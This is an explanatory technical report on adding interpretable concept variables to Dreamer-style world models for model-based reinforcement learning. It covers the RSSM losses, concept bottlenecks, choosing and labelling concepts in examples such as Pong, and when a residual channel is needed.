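# Interpretable Concept Variables in Learned World Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning

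## What a Dreamer-style world model is and what concept variables add

Model-based reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by learning to predict the results of its actions. The predictions come from a neural network called the world model, which compresses what has happened so far into a latent state, a vector of some thousands of numbers, and uses that vector to predict what comes next. The numbers are unlabeled, and a person who inspects them learns almost nothing. A concept variable is a component of the model whose meaning the designer fixes in advance, such as the height of a ball or whether a robot's gripper holds a cup. Research on interpretable world models aims to base the predictions on such variables, ideally without making the predictions worse.

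### Reinforcement learning, with Pong as the example

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly picks an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward from its environment. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that maps its internal state to an action. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the goal as maximising the expected value of Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ), the sum of rewards over all steps, where sₜ is the state and aₜ the action at step t.

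Atari Pong is a convenient small case. The *Pong* page of the Farama Foundation, which maintains the standard software interface to Atari games, explains that the agent controls the right paddle, the computer controls the left, and each tries to keep the ball out of its own goal and put it into the other's. The agent receives a reward of +1 for winning a point and −1 for losing one, which matches the scoring the foundation lists for the two-player version. Play stops when one side has 21 points, so final scores run from −21 to 21. The agent sees a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels and has six joystick actions, which in practice amount to up, down and stay.

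A person can write down the whole state of this game in eight numbers: four for the ball's position and velocity, two for the paddle heights, and two for the score. The console's full memory is only 128 bytes, which the Farama Foundation's interface can provide to an agent instead of the image. At its default size, DreamerV3, the world-model agent described below, uses 8,192 numbers for one of the two parts of its latent state.

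An agent can learn Pong without a world model, by trial and error on the real game. But as Oh (2026) explains in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, such learning needs a great many interactions, and outside games each one can be slow, expensive or dangerous. With a world model, the agent can practise on predictions instead. Oh reserves "trajectory" for a sequence of real steps and "rollout" for a sequence that the model generates.

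### DreamerV3, one step at a time

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, the third version of an agent that trains its policy on a world model's predictions. A revised version of the paper appeared in *Nature* as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025). A single set of hyperparameters worked on more than 150 tasks. On Pong, the agent scored −4 after 400,000 frames, about two hours of play, and 20 after 200 million frames. The human reference player scored 15, and random play scored −21. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents a successor, Dreamer 4, as a way to address earlier models' difficulty predicting how objects interact in complex environments. Concept-based designs usually start from DreamerV3, which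 has a compact recurrent state.

The world model is a recurrent state-space model, or RSSM. At step t it has the new frame xₜ, the previous action aₜ₋₁ and its own previous latent state, and it computes:

```
sequence model                hₜ = seq(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
encoder (posterior)           zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)
dynamics predictor (prior)    ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)
reward head                   r̂ₜ ~ p(r̂ₜ | hₜ, zₜ)
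continue head                 n̂ₜ ~ p(n̂ₜ | hₜ, zₜ)
decoder                       x̂ₜ ~ p(x̂ₜ | hₜ, zₜ)
```

The sign ~ means "sampled from". The continuation flag n is 1 while the episode continues and 0 when it ends. Hafner and colleagues write this flag as c, but this report uses n because c has another meaning in the concept literature.

In Pong, for example, the next frame might show the ball in mid-court. Before that frame comes in, the sequence model computes h, the deterministic part of the latent state, from the last latent state and the last action. The sequence model is a gated recurrent unit, a standard network for updating a running summary. h serves as memory, which the model needs because a still frame doesn't show which way the ball is moving. The encoder, a convolutional network, then combines h with the new frame and outputs probabilities for z, the stochastic part. z is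 a list of categorical variables, each with 64 possible codes in the default model of 200 million parameters, and the model samples one code for each variable.

The z inferred using the frame gives the posterior state. The dynamics predictor predicts z from h alone, which gives the prior state. The sequence model and dynamics predictor together form the transition, which moves the model from one latent state to the next without using the frame. Three heads take h and z as input. The decoder reconstructs the frame, the reward head predicts the reward, and the continue head predicts whether the episode continues.

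Training runs over stored sequences of real play and minimises, on average over the sampled z,

```
L = Σₜ ( 1 · L_pred  +  1 · L_dyn  +  0.1 · L_rep )

L_pred = − ln p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(nₜ | hₜ, zₜ)
L_dyn  = max( 1, KL[ sg(q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ) ] )
L_rep  = max( 1, KL[ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ sg(p(zₜ | hₜ)) ] )
```

L_pred is the prediction error, which grows as the heads give less probability to the actual frame, reward and flag. The other two terms both contain the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between posterior and prior, which measures how much information the frame added to what was already in h. They differ in where they place the stop-gradient, sg, which makes training treat whatever is inside it as a constant. L_dyn pulls the prior towards the posterior, which improves the predictions. L_rep, which has a tenth of the weight, pulls the posterior towards the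 prior, which makes the encoding easier to predict. Because of the max(1, …), a term has no gradient once its KL divergence falls below 1 nat, about 1.44 bits.

Dreamer's Atari tests used "sticky actions", meaning the game sometimes repeats the previous command instead of carrying out the new one. To illustrate the floor's effect, suppose the prior gives a 75 per cent chance that the paddle follows the new command and a 25 per cent chance that it repeats the old move, and everything else on the screen is predictable. If the paddle follows the new command, the frame's KL divergence is −ln 0.75 ≈ 0.29 nats, which is below the floor, so neither KL term changes any weights. If it repeats the old move, the divergence is −ln 0.25 ≈ 1.39 nats, which is above the floor, so both terms change the weights.

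This balance matters for finding concepts in the latent state later. Hafner and colleagues note that complex scenes full of irrelevant detail need a strong pull towards predictability, while simple graphics in which single pixels matter need a weak one. The floor and the small weight on L_rep are their compromise. If the balance is badly set, the latent state could lose details as small as Pong's ball, which takes up only a handful of the frame's 33,600 pixels.

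### How the policy learns from imagined rollouts

An imagined rollout starts from a latent state that the model computed from replayed real gameplay. The actor, or policy network, takes sₜ = (hₜ, zₜ) and outputs an action. The sequence model then computes the next h, the prior supplies the next z, and the reward and continue heads supply r and n. This loop repeats for 16 steps (the 2023 hyperparameter table lists 15). Each step covers four Atari frames, so a rollout covers about one second of Pong at 60 frames per second.

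A rally can easily outlast that. A second network, the critic, therefore estimates the total future reward from any latent state, and it learns to predict this target, the λ-return:

```
Rᵏₜ = rₜ + γ nₜ ( (1 − λ) vₜ + λ Rᵏₜ₊₁ ),     with Rᵏ = v at the last step
```

Here Rᵏ is the λ-return, v is the critic's own estimate, γ = 0.997 discounts later rewards, and λ = 0.95. The computation runs backwards from the end of the rollout, where the critic's estimate stands in for everything later, and at each earlier step it blends that estimate with the rewards the rollout contains. The actor then minimises

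```
− Σₜ [ sg( (Rᵏₜ − vₜ) / max(1, S) ) · ln π(aₜ | sₜ)  +  η · H(π) ]
```

An action becomes more probable if its return was higher than the critic's estimate, and less probable if it was lower. S is the smoothed gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of returns, which keeps update sizes comparable across games. H is the entropy of the policy π, which measures how varied its choices are. The entropy term, weighted by η = 0.0003, maintains some exploration.

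The actor, critic and reward head work directly on h and z, without using the decoder. During real play, the agent samples its actions from the actor without planning ahead. Someone who wants to know why the agent moved the paddle up therefore has to examine h and z, which are both long vectors.

### Why a decodable state is still unreadable

The decoder can turn an imagined state into a picture. Hafner and colleagues gave the model five frames of a maze or a walking robot, plus the later actions, and decoded 45 further frames without showing it any more of the video. The imagined states clearly contain the visual information. *MuDreamer* (2024), which presents a variant of Dreamer without reconstruction, attributes this to the pixel loss, which forces all information about the observation through the hidden state. When Hafner and colleagues cut off one learning signal at a time on 14 tasks,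 they found that Dreamer's performance depended mostly on reconstruction and much less on reward and value prediction.

The loss does not determine where information is stored or in what form. If you swap two codes of one variable in z and swap the matching weights in every network that reads or writes them, every prediction and loss term stays the same. Nor does the loss favor storing the ball's height in a single unit of h over spreading it across two thousand units that also encode the paddle and the score. The decoder can use whatever code emerges because it is trained to do so, but a human reader has had no such training.

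A decoded picture shows what the state contains, but it also can't show which of that information the reward head used. The head might predict a lost point from the ball's path or from something that merely tends to accompany lost points, and the picture would look the same in both cases.

### The concept bottleneck

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) addresses the same difficulty in ordinary image classifiers. The first part of the network computes concepts from the input, c = f(x), and the second computes the answer from the concepts alone, y = g(c). (The paper uses f and g the other way round.) In the main example, x is a knee x-ray, c holds ten clinical findings such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and y is a grade for the severity of arthritis.

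Pong provides a toy example. Let x be two successive frames in which the ball is about to reach the right edge. Let c contain the height at which the ball will cross that edge (say 90) and the height of the agent's paddle (say 60). Let g predict a reward of −1 if the two heights differ by more than 8 pixels, and 0 otherwise. Here g predicts −1, and we can see from c that the reason is the 30-pixel gap. If we overwrite the paddle height with 88, the prediction becomes 0.

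Koh and colleagues build a concept bottleneck by resizing one layer of an existing network to one unit per concept and adding a loss that pushes each unit towards its label. The concept predictor f and the task predictor g can be trained separately, with g trained on the true concept values; in sequence, with g trained on the outputs of f; or jointly, on a weighted sum of concept loss and task loss. The joint model's accuracy was fairly close to that of the unrestricted network. Its error was lower on the x-rays, at 0.418 against 0.441, and slightly higher on a bird dataset with 112 attributes and 200 species, where it misclassified 19.9 per cent against 17.5.

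The design assumes that once the concepts are known, the input adds no information about the answer. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers, writes this assumption as y ⊥ x | c. The assumption fails if the paddle height is removed from the Pong example. Then either accuracy drops or the remaining entry also encodes the missing information, which researchers call leakage.

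### Three claims that need separate evidence

A claim that a world model has concept variables may mean that a concept can be read from the model, that the model's predictions depend on the concept, or that a person can change the concept and get the expected effect. In practice, some of these can be true without the others, and an overseer has a different reason to want each.

Reading off means that the component labelled "ball height" matches the true height on new data. An overseer wants this to see what situation the model's predictions start from and to tell a perception error from a reasoning error. Some evidence suggests that this sort of view helps. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) showed 70 people videos of a DreamerV3 agent failing at a fictional coffee recipe. Some participants also saw generated images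 of the surroundings in which the agent would have acted correctly. They identified the cause of failure in 65 per cent of cases, against 27 per cent for the other participants. The study supports the case for readable models more than any particular design, because the explanations were pictures rather than concept variables and the researchers had deliberately overfitted the agents to make them fail.

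A unit can also match a concept's labels well without tracking the concept itself. Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, traced learned concepts back to the input and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful. In Pong, the computer's paddle tends to follow the ball, so a "ball height" unit could score well by tracking that paddle instead, but it would become inaccurate if the opponent played differently.

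Dependence means that the model computes its predictions from the concept. A network can instead output accurate concepts on one branch and compute its answer on another. Koh and colleagues trained such a model on the bird data. Its error of 16.2 per cent was lower than that of any of their bottleneck models, but overwriting its concepts did not change its answer. A readout of "obstacle ahead" gives an overseer no reason to trust an agent if the agent's reward predictions come from other units, because the readout can stay correct while the predictions go wrong.

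The expected effect of an edit is the most demanding and most useful of the three, since it lets a person correct a mistake during operation or ask what the model would predict if the ball were lower. Correcting just two of the ten x-ray findings reduced the error in Koh and colleagues' models from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a joint model with very little weight on the concept loss, putting in the true values made the predictions slightly worse. Models with a linear g also gained less from corrections than models with a small nonlinear one, although their accuracies before any correction were similar, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why. High task accuracy and high concept accuracy therefore don't establish that edits will work. For example, edits can fail when the model has an unlabelled side channel from input to answer, because the channel may still carry the concept's old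 value after the edit.

### Where concepts can enter a world model

A classifier has one path from input to answer. Dreamer has several, plus a loop through time, so a designer must choose where the concepts go:

```
Ordinary Dreamer
  xₜ → encoder → (hₜ, zₜ) → decoder, reward head, continue head
  (hₜ, zₜ) + aₜ → transition → (hₜ₊₁, zₜ₊₁)

Concepts before all the heads
  (hₜ, zₜ) → CONCEPTS → decoder, reward head, continue head
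  (hₜ, zₜ) + aₜ → transition → (hₜ₊₁, zₜ₊₁)

Concepts before the reward head only
  (hₜ, zₜ) → CONCEPTS → reward head
  (hₜ, zₜ) → decoder, continue head
  (hₜ, zₜ) + aₜ → transition → (hₜ₊₁, zₜ₊₁)

Concepts inside the transition
  CONCEPTSₜ + aₜ → transition → CONCEPTSₜ₊₁ → heads
```

If the concepts come before all the heads, every prediction at a given step depends on them. The decoder makes this hard because it has to reproduce the whole frame, and eight numbers don't determine every pixel of a richer game. Designers therefore tend to add a residual channel of unlabelled dimensions or give each concept a small vector instead of a single number. The transition still computes the next state from h and z, so overwriting the paddle height in this layer changes the current frame and reward, but at the next imagined step the paddle is back where it was.

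A concept layer placed only before the reward head needs to carry much less information. In Pong, two yes-or-no concepts would be enough: "ball has left on the right" and "ball has left on the left". The reward prediction becomes fully explicit, and the decoder keeps its full capacity. However, how the model predicts that the ball will leave on the right remains as obscure as before.

An edit made inside the transition can persist, since each step's concepts feed the next. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Röder, Benad and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this arrangement. It extends DreamerV3 with a vector that a separate encoder estimates from recent play, and in one variant this vector feeds the sequence model and the heads. Shifting a dimension that encoded gravity correctly made objects in the imagined rollouts fall faster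 or slower. This shows that a variable in this position can steer a rollout, but nobody had assigned the dimension its meaning beforehand, so it remains open how well a designer can choose what such a variable stands for. A transition that runs on concepts alone also needs a complete set of them. If the ball's velocity is missing, no network can compute the ball's next position, and any error in the first step carries into the second.

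In all of these designs, the actor may still take h and z directly as input. If it does, the concepts explain the predictions the policy trained on, but the policy is still a function of two unlabelled vectors.

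## Choosing the concepts and obtaining labels

A designer who wants concept variables in a world model has to choose the concepts and find training labels for them. Which concepts are needed depends on where they sit in the model. Concepts that feed the reward head must determine the reward, and those that feed the decoder must determine the image. Concepts inside the transition model must determine their own next values, as far as those are predictable. A list of concepts can meet one of these requirements and fail another.

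### A ball in a five-cell corridor

A ball moves through a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5. It moves one cell per step and turns round at each end. The reward is 1 whenever the ball is in cell 5 and 0 otherwise.

If position is the only concept and its value is 3, the next position is 2 or 4 with probability ½ each, because over a long run the ball passes through cell 3 equally often in each direction. This is one bit of uncertainty (−½ log₂ ½ − ½ log₂ ½ = 1). The ball spends six of every eight steps in interior cells, which each have one bit of uncertainty, and the other two at the end cells, where the next position is certain. The average is therefore 0.75 bits per step. Adding the direction of travel as a second concept removes all of this uncertainty.

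A set of concepts has the Markov property if its current values and the action predict its next values as well as the whole history would. Position alone lacks this property because earlier positions would improve the prediction. For example, a ball that was in cell 2 a step ago and is now in cell 3 will be in cell 4 next. Some uncertainty can remain even when the property holds. If a random draw decided the ball's direction at each step, one bit of uncertainty would remain whatever concepts we chose, and position would be a good state.

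| Concepts | Reward now | Their own next values | The current picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the cell number odd? | no | yes | no |
| Is the ball in cell 5? | yes | no | no |
| Position | yes | no | yes |
| Position and direction | yes | yes | yes |

The odd-or-even concept flips at every step, so its current value perfectly predicts its next one, but when the value is "odd" the ball is in cell 5 only a quarter of the time. Position and direction together may still not determine everything in the picture. If a lamp on the wall flickered at random, they would still determine the reward and their own next values, but not whether the lamp should be drawn lit.

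Predicting reward is the easiest demand to meet for the current step, but an imagined rollout also needs later rewards. A ball in cell 2 that is moving right will reach cell 5 in three steps, but a model that has only the ball's position gives this a probability of ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight. *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes the general point that a representation that supports predictions of future reward under any sequence of actions has to encode the transitions as well as the reward function. Such a representation can still be small. In the paper's example, a grid world shrinks to three latent cells, and every action sequence still produces the same rewards.

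*Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) formalizes these requirements for an encoder that compresses an agent's history. If the encoding predicts the expected reward and the distribution of its own next value, it satisfies the condition that Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) called model-irrelevance. An observation-predictive encoding must instead predict the reward and the distribution of the next observation. A weaker condition requires predicting only the expected next encoding. This would be a poor substitute in the corridor, because the expected next position from cell 3 is 3, but the ball is never there on the next step.

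Predicting every future picture isn't always enough either. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, points out that two histories with the same visual future can still differ in reward. This would happen in the corridor if an invisible switch turned the reward in cell 5 on and off.

### The same demands in Pong

In Pong, two yes-or-no concepts, whether the ball was lost on the right and whether it was lost on the left, are enough to predict the current reward. A concept set that predicts its own next values also needs the ball's position and velocity, the positions of both paddles and, with sticky actions, the previous command. The score has little effect on where the ball goes, but the decoder has to reconstruct the score and the continue head needs it to predict the end of the game.

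Concept lists from work on policies don't necessarily carry over to world models. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) trained agents whose policies act only on concepts. For Pong it used seven: the ball's two coordinates and two velocities, and the velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) of the agent's paddle. A policy given the true values of these seven concepts reached the maximum score.

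The same seven concepts are a poor basis for a world model, though. They leave out the opponent's paddle, so they don't determine whether the opponent will return the ball. They also give the ball's height only relative to the agent's paddle, so a model can't compute when the ball will hit the upper wall. A good player can adjust to these events when it sees them, but a world model gets no new frames during a rollout and so can't correct its predictions.

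### How much a transition error can cost

If a concept set leaves out information that the transition model needs, the model will make errors however long it trains. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh proved in 2002, bounds how far such errors can distort the model's estimate of long-run reward. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) restates the lemma and improves the bound.

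Take one fixed policy and run it both in the real environment and in the model. Its value in a state is the expected sum of later rewards, discounted by γ per step. Rewards lie between 0 and R_max. Let e_R be the model's largest error in predicted reward. Let e_P be its largest transition error in total variation, which is the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states. (Lobel and Parr use the L1 distance, which is twice as large, so their formula has an extra 2 in the denominator.) Let D be the largest gap between true and predicted value. Then

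```
D  ≤  e_R  +  γ · e_P · R_max/(1 − γ)  +  γ · D

D  ≤  e_R/(1 − γ)  +  γ · e_P · R_max/(1 − γ)²
```

The first line adds up the possible errors in one step. The predicted reward may be off by e_R. A share e_P of the probability may go to the wrong state, and a wrong state can change the value by at most its full range, R_max/(1 − γ). The line also includes the gap that remains at the next step, discounted once. Solving for D gives the second line.

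With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1, perfect reward prediction and e_P = 0.001 per step, the bound is 0.99 × 0.001/0.0001 = 9.9, about a tenth of the maximum of 100. A reward error would have to be 0.099, or 99 times as large, to allow the same gap, because it is multiplied by only one factor of 1/(1 − γ). At DreamerV3's discount of 0.997, the same transition error allows a gap of 111 out of 333, or a third of the maximum. Lobel and Parr show that if the agent also chooses its policy using the model, that policy can fall short of the best policy by twice the gap.

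These figures are worst cases. Lobel and Parr construct an environment that comes close to them. One state pays 1 at every step and another pays 0, and in reality the agent never leaves the paying state. The model gives a 0.001 chance per step of slipping into the other state, from which there is no way back. Every error then points in the harmful direction, and nothing ever undoes it. Even here the gap is 9.0 and not 9.9, because the older derivation lets the misplaced probability grow without limit, past the total of 1. Their corrected bound, which this example meets exactly, is

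```
D  ≤  1/(1 − γ)  −  (1 − e_R)/(1 − γ(1 − e_P))        for R_max = 1
```

The correction matters more for larger errors. At e_P = 0.02, the original formula gives 198, which is useless on a scale of 100, while the corrected one gives 66.

In most environments, model errors affect values less than this. In Pong, for example, the serve after each point removes most of the error that built up during the rally. The effect is smaller still in the corridor. A model with position alone misplaces half the probability at every interior cell, so e_P = 0.5 and even the corrected bound is 98, but the values it computes are off by at most about 0.9. The error is this small because the model's imagined ball, although it moves at random, visits cell 5 one step in eight on average, as the real ball does. The model still predicts poorly, since it gives a one-in-eight chance to a reward that is certain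 to arrive in three steps, so a small value error is weak evidence that a model predicts accurately.

The lemma also uses the largest error over all states, including states that the policy never visits. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents a second version that uses the average error over the training data and adds a term for how far the evaluated policy departs from the one that collected the data. This version is closer to what a designer can measure, but the added term grows as the agent learns new behavior.

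### Picking concepts from a long list

A related result bounds the loss from merging states that share all their concept values. Suppose the value of each action under the best policy differs by at most ε between any two merged states. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016) showed that a policy built on the merged states then loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)². Raman, Milani and Fang (2026) use this bound to choose concepts automatically in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*.

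In their small example, an agent moves left, moves right or stays put in a loop of four cells, where cells 1 and 3 give a reward. If the designer may keep only one concept, "is the cell number even?" gives an average return of 9.5 and "is it divisible by 3?" gives 9.1, because the second concept groups cell 1 with two cells that give no reward. The odd-or-even concept failed in the five-cell corridor, where only cell 5 gives a reward. A concept's usefulness therefore depends on the reward as well as on the movement.

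For real tasks, their algorithm needs a list of candidate concepts and the action values of an agent that has already learned the task. It looks for the k concepts that leave the smallest differences in action value between merged states, while separating most pairs of states that call for different actions. Finding the best set is NP-hard, so the algorithm works on a sample of states from the agent's play. In tests where it selected a quarter of the candidates and used true concept values, it beat the best of three simple selection rules by 159 per cent on CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), 44 per cent on insulin dosing for a simulated patient, and 28 per cent on a key-and-door puzzle. In Pong, with 228 candidates, it did poorly with true concept values but did best when a network predicted them.

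An agent needs both enough concepts and accurate concept predictors, and neither makes up for a lack of the other. On CartPole, the agent scored at most 38 out of 100 with two concepts, and at most 43 with concept predictors that were 85 per cent accurate. It reached 77 with three concepts and 95 per cent accuracy. In Pong, even 95 per cent accuracy was not enough for near-optimal play. Raman and colleagues also prove that nearly perfect concept predictors can still confuse the two states the agent most needs to tell apart, if the errors fall in the worst possible places.

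Such a selection is a minimum for a world model, because it preserves the distinctions that matter for one policy's action values, while the policy trained inside a world model keeps changing. The selection also doesn't guarantee the Markov property, because two states with similar action values can lead to different concept values at the next step.

### Binary, categorical, continuous and relational concepts

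A model can represent the same fact in several forms. Raman and colleagues use binary concepts, made by cutting each quantity at fixed thresholds, as in "ball velocity below −1". Binary concepts suit short rules, but a set of them can lack the Markov property even if the underlying quantities have it. A concept such as "the ball is in the right half" stays constant for many steps and then flips, and the time of the flip depends on the exact position, which thresholding discards.

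Ye and colleagues instead treat each Pong concept as a categorical variable with between 88 and 704 possible values. This keeps the detail, but an ordinary classification loss ignores the order of the categories, so an error of one pixel counts as much as an error of eighty. For Boxing, they count any predicted position within 5 pixels of the truth as correct. They allow no such tolerance for Pong, where the concept error is 24 per cent although the agent gets the full reward.

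Continuous concepts preserve distance, and most concept models use them. According to Knab and colleagues, they are more prone to leakage than discrete ones, since a real number's exact value can carry extra information. They also cause a problem in world models, because a network that predicts one number with a squared-error loss learns the average of the possible outcomes. It would predict cell 3 for a ball that is equally likely to be in cell 2 or cell 4. A concept that holds a probability for each cell avoids this problem. Dreamer's z already takes that form, with probabilities over codes.

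Any of these forms also needs a value for "absent", such as when the ball in Pong is off the screen between points. Knab and colleagues note that a zero often stands for weak evidence, definite absence and missing information alike. In the key-and-door puzzle, Ye and colleagues use grid coordinates that start at (1, 1) and record a missing key as (0, 0).

Relational concepts describe two or more objects together. In *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, Kori and Russo (2026) arrange single-object and relational concepts in one table with a row and a column for each object. For a robot with a red block and a blue block in front of it, the diagonal entry for the red block holds its position, colour and velocity, and the entry for the two blocks can record that one leans on the other. They define each relation as a function of the two objects' attributes, so in principle it adds no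 information, though it can make the rest of the model much simpler. But the table grows with the square of the number of objects.

### What relations revealed about Pong agents

The clearest demonstration of relational concepts in reinforcement learning comes from policies. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) introduced Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents (SCoBots), which choose actions in three stages. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen with their positions, sizes and colours. A fixed set of functions then computes relations such as distance and velocity. Finally, a small neural network learns to pick actions from these values. After training, the researchers convert the network into a decision tree that a person can follow. On nine Atari games, the agents did about as well as ordinary deep networks,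 or better.

The tree for Pong unexpectedly chose its moves mainly by the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The opponent follows the ball so closely that Delfosse and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.996 between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle over 100,000 frames of random play. The ball also flickers, so the opponent's paddle may well have been the more reliable signal.

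To check this, Delfosse and colleagues hid the opponent's paddle while leaving it in play. Both the SCoBots and the ordinary deep agents fell to the level of random play. The deep agents' importance maps, which highlight the pixels that influence a decision, had marked the ball and both paddles, which suggested sensible play. Because hiding the paddle produces frames unlike any in training, a network could fail on them for other reasons. They therefore also tested a variant in which the paddle stays visible but stops moving after each return, and they cite both sets of results as evidence against the maps. This concern is weaker for the SCoBots, because the decision tree shows the rule directly.

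Deleting the opponent from the list of objects and retraining fixed the problem. The new agent played both versions of the game and scored 17.5 in the normal one, compared with 17.2 before the change and 16.4 for the deep agent. Leaving the opponent off the list from the start would have prevented the problem, but nobody knew beforehand that the agent could use it as a shortcut.

The same deletion would harm a world model. The agent wins a point when the opponent's paddle misses the ball, so the reward depends on the rare frames in which the paddle and the ball are at different heights. The model therefore needs the two heights as separate concepts, and its training data must include enough frames in which they differ.

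Delfosse and colleagues also tested their agents without the relations. The neural version got clearly worse in only one of nine games, because a network can compute a distance from two positions. The decision trees got worse in six. A designer who plans to use a linear or tree-shaped reward head should therefore supply relations explicitly. With a neural head, explicit relations mostly help people understand the model. Object lists can also omit information the agent needs. For example, the maze in Ms. Pac-Man is not an object with a position, and the agent can't plan a route without it.

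### Where the labels come from

A simulator is the best source of labels when there is one. Ye and colleagues read exact concept values from the source code of CartPole and two grid puzzles, so each label took no extra work. For Atari games, researchers work out which bytes of the console's memory store each object's position. This takes some work for each game and introduces slight errors, but the mapping then labels every frame with almost no further effort. Labeling this way is so fast that SCoBots took 7.5 hours to train on average, compared with 10.8 for the deep agents. Neither method works for images from a robot's camera, because there is no source code or console memory to read the concepts from.

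Outside games, a detector or segmentation model can outline each object in an image, which gives its position and size. Computing velocity requires comparing frames, and someone still has to match each outline to a concept. Masks of small objects, such as those the segmentation model SAM2 produces for Pong's ball, are worth testing separately before anyone relies on them. Delfosse and colleagues estimated how accurate a policy's labels need to be by corrupting them with a 5 per cent chance of missing an object and random position errors with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. The neural version of their agents learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo. A transition model may need more accurate labels, because a velocity computed from two such positions has an error with a standard deviation of 3√2, or about 4.2 pixels per step, which could exceed the actual movement of Pong's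 ball.

Human annotation works for anything that a person can see, but the amount matters. Earlier concept-based agents needed a label for every state they met in training, between 1 million and 15 million in the tasks that Ye and colleagues studied. Their method, LICORICE, gets by with 300 to 5,000. It repeats the following loop, five times in the case of Pong:

1. The current policy plays, and the method keeps each state with a probability of 10 per cent, so that the candidates aren't long runs of nearly identical frames.
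2. Five separately trained concept networks predict the concepts of each candidate.
3. The annotator labels the states on which the five networks disagree most.
4. The concept predictor trains on all the labels so far. It then stays fixed while the policy trains on its outputs.

Removing any one part of the method lowered performance in at least one environment. With a single round of labelling, the reward on CartPole fell to 53 per cent of the maximum, because early play never reaches the states that a skilled agent visits. When disagreement was not used to choose which states to label, the reward on one of the grid puzzles fell from 99 to 58 per cent. The loop should suit Dreamer, whose stored sequences could serve as the candidates for labelling, although Ye and colleagues tested it only on agents without a world model.

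Even the reduced number of labels would take people a lot of work. Pong's 5,000 labelled states have seven values each, which would take about 97 hours to label at ten seconds per value. People also cannot determine a paddle's acceleration from a single frame. Ye and colleagues did not study human mistakes, since they took the labels from the simulators and game memory and treated them as a person's perfect answers.

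They then replaced the simulated person with GPT-4o, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2024. The table gives each reward as a fraction of what a policy earns with true concept values. The error is the share of concept values that are wrong, except on CartPole, where it is the mean squared error.

| Task | Labelled states | Reward, true labels | GPT-4o's label error | Reward, GPT-4o labels |
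|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Key-and-door puzzle | 300 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Moving obstacles | 300 | 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| Boxing | 3,000 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Pong | 5,000 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.13 |

Much stronger models have appeared since, so these error rates are outdated and a designer should measure those of a current model. Errors probably still vary greatly from concept to concept. On CartPole, GPT-4o's squared error was 0.01 for the cart's position and 0.63 for the pole's angular velocity, which an annotator can estimate only from several frames and with some knowledge of the simulator's units. It makes sense to check an automatic annotator separately on each concept, using a few hundred states with known values, and to compute velocities from positions instead of asking for them. Extra labels from a poor annotator don't reliably help. In some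 of the tasks, concept error and reward fluctuated as the number of GPT-4o labels grew.

This check is needed even when the agent scores well, because a high reward does not show that the displayed concept values are correct. In Pong, three simpler ways of choosing which states to label produced concept predictors that were wrong on 54 to 60 per cent of values, yet their agents still earned 94 to 98 per cent of the maximum reward. Some of those errors may have been small, and some of the concepts, such as jerk, may hardly matter for play.

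Vision-language models can also propose the concepts themselves. Knab and colleagues distinguish choosing and defining the concepts from recognising them in the data. A language model can supply a list of concept names, and a network that scores how well an image matches a phrase can then recognise those concepts without any labels. They note that this may only replace the strong assumption that labels exist with another strong assumption, that the pretrained model represents the domain accurately. Known rules can also replace some of the labels. In the corridor, for example, the rule that the ball moves exactly one cell per step excludes most wrong sequences of positions.

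### When a residual channel is necessary

Once labels exist, a designer can test whether the concept set is complete by training two predictors and comparing their errors on new data. The first receives the true concept values and the action, and the second also receives the full latent state, h and z. In the corridor, with position as the only concept, the first predictor would have 0.75 bits of uncertainty per step, while the second would have almost none if h has retained the direction. A gap like this means the latent state contains information that the concepts lack. If there is no gap, either the concept set is complete or the latent state lacks the missing information too.

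The comparison has to be made separately for each head and for the transition. In Pong, the reward head should show no gap with the two concepts for a lost ball, so a residual channel there would only let the model bypass the concepts. The decoder will nearly always show a gap, and will then need a residual channel unless the designer accepts inexact reconstructions. Kim argues that reconstruction is harmful when it uses up limited capacity on details that don't affect action.

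The transition is the difficult case. If the missing information has a name, as direction does, adding it as a concept is better than adding a residual channel, because a person can then read and change it. A residual channel makes sense when the missing information has no convenient name or is too expensive to label, such as the way a cloth folds. Leaving the information out is risky even if the designer can accept worse predictions, because it can lead to leakage, as Knab and colleagues warn. For example, "position" might come to encode direction in its decimal places.

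## Passing every prediction through a concept layer

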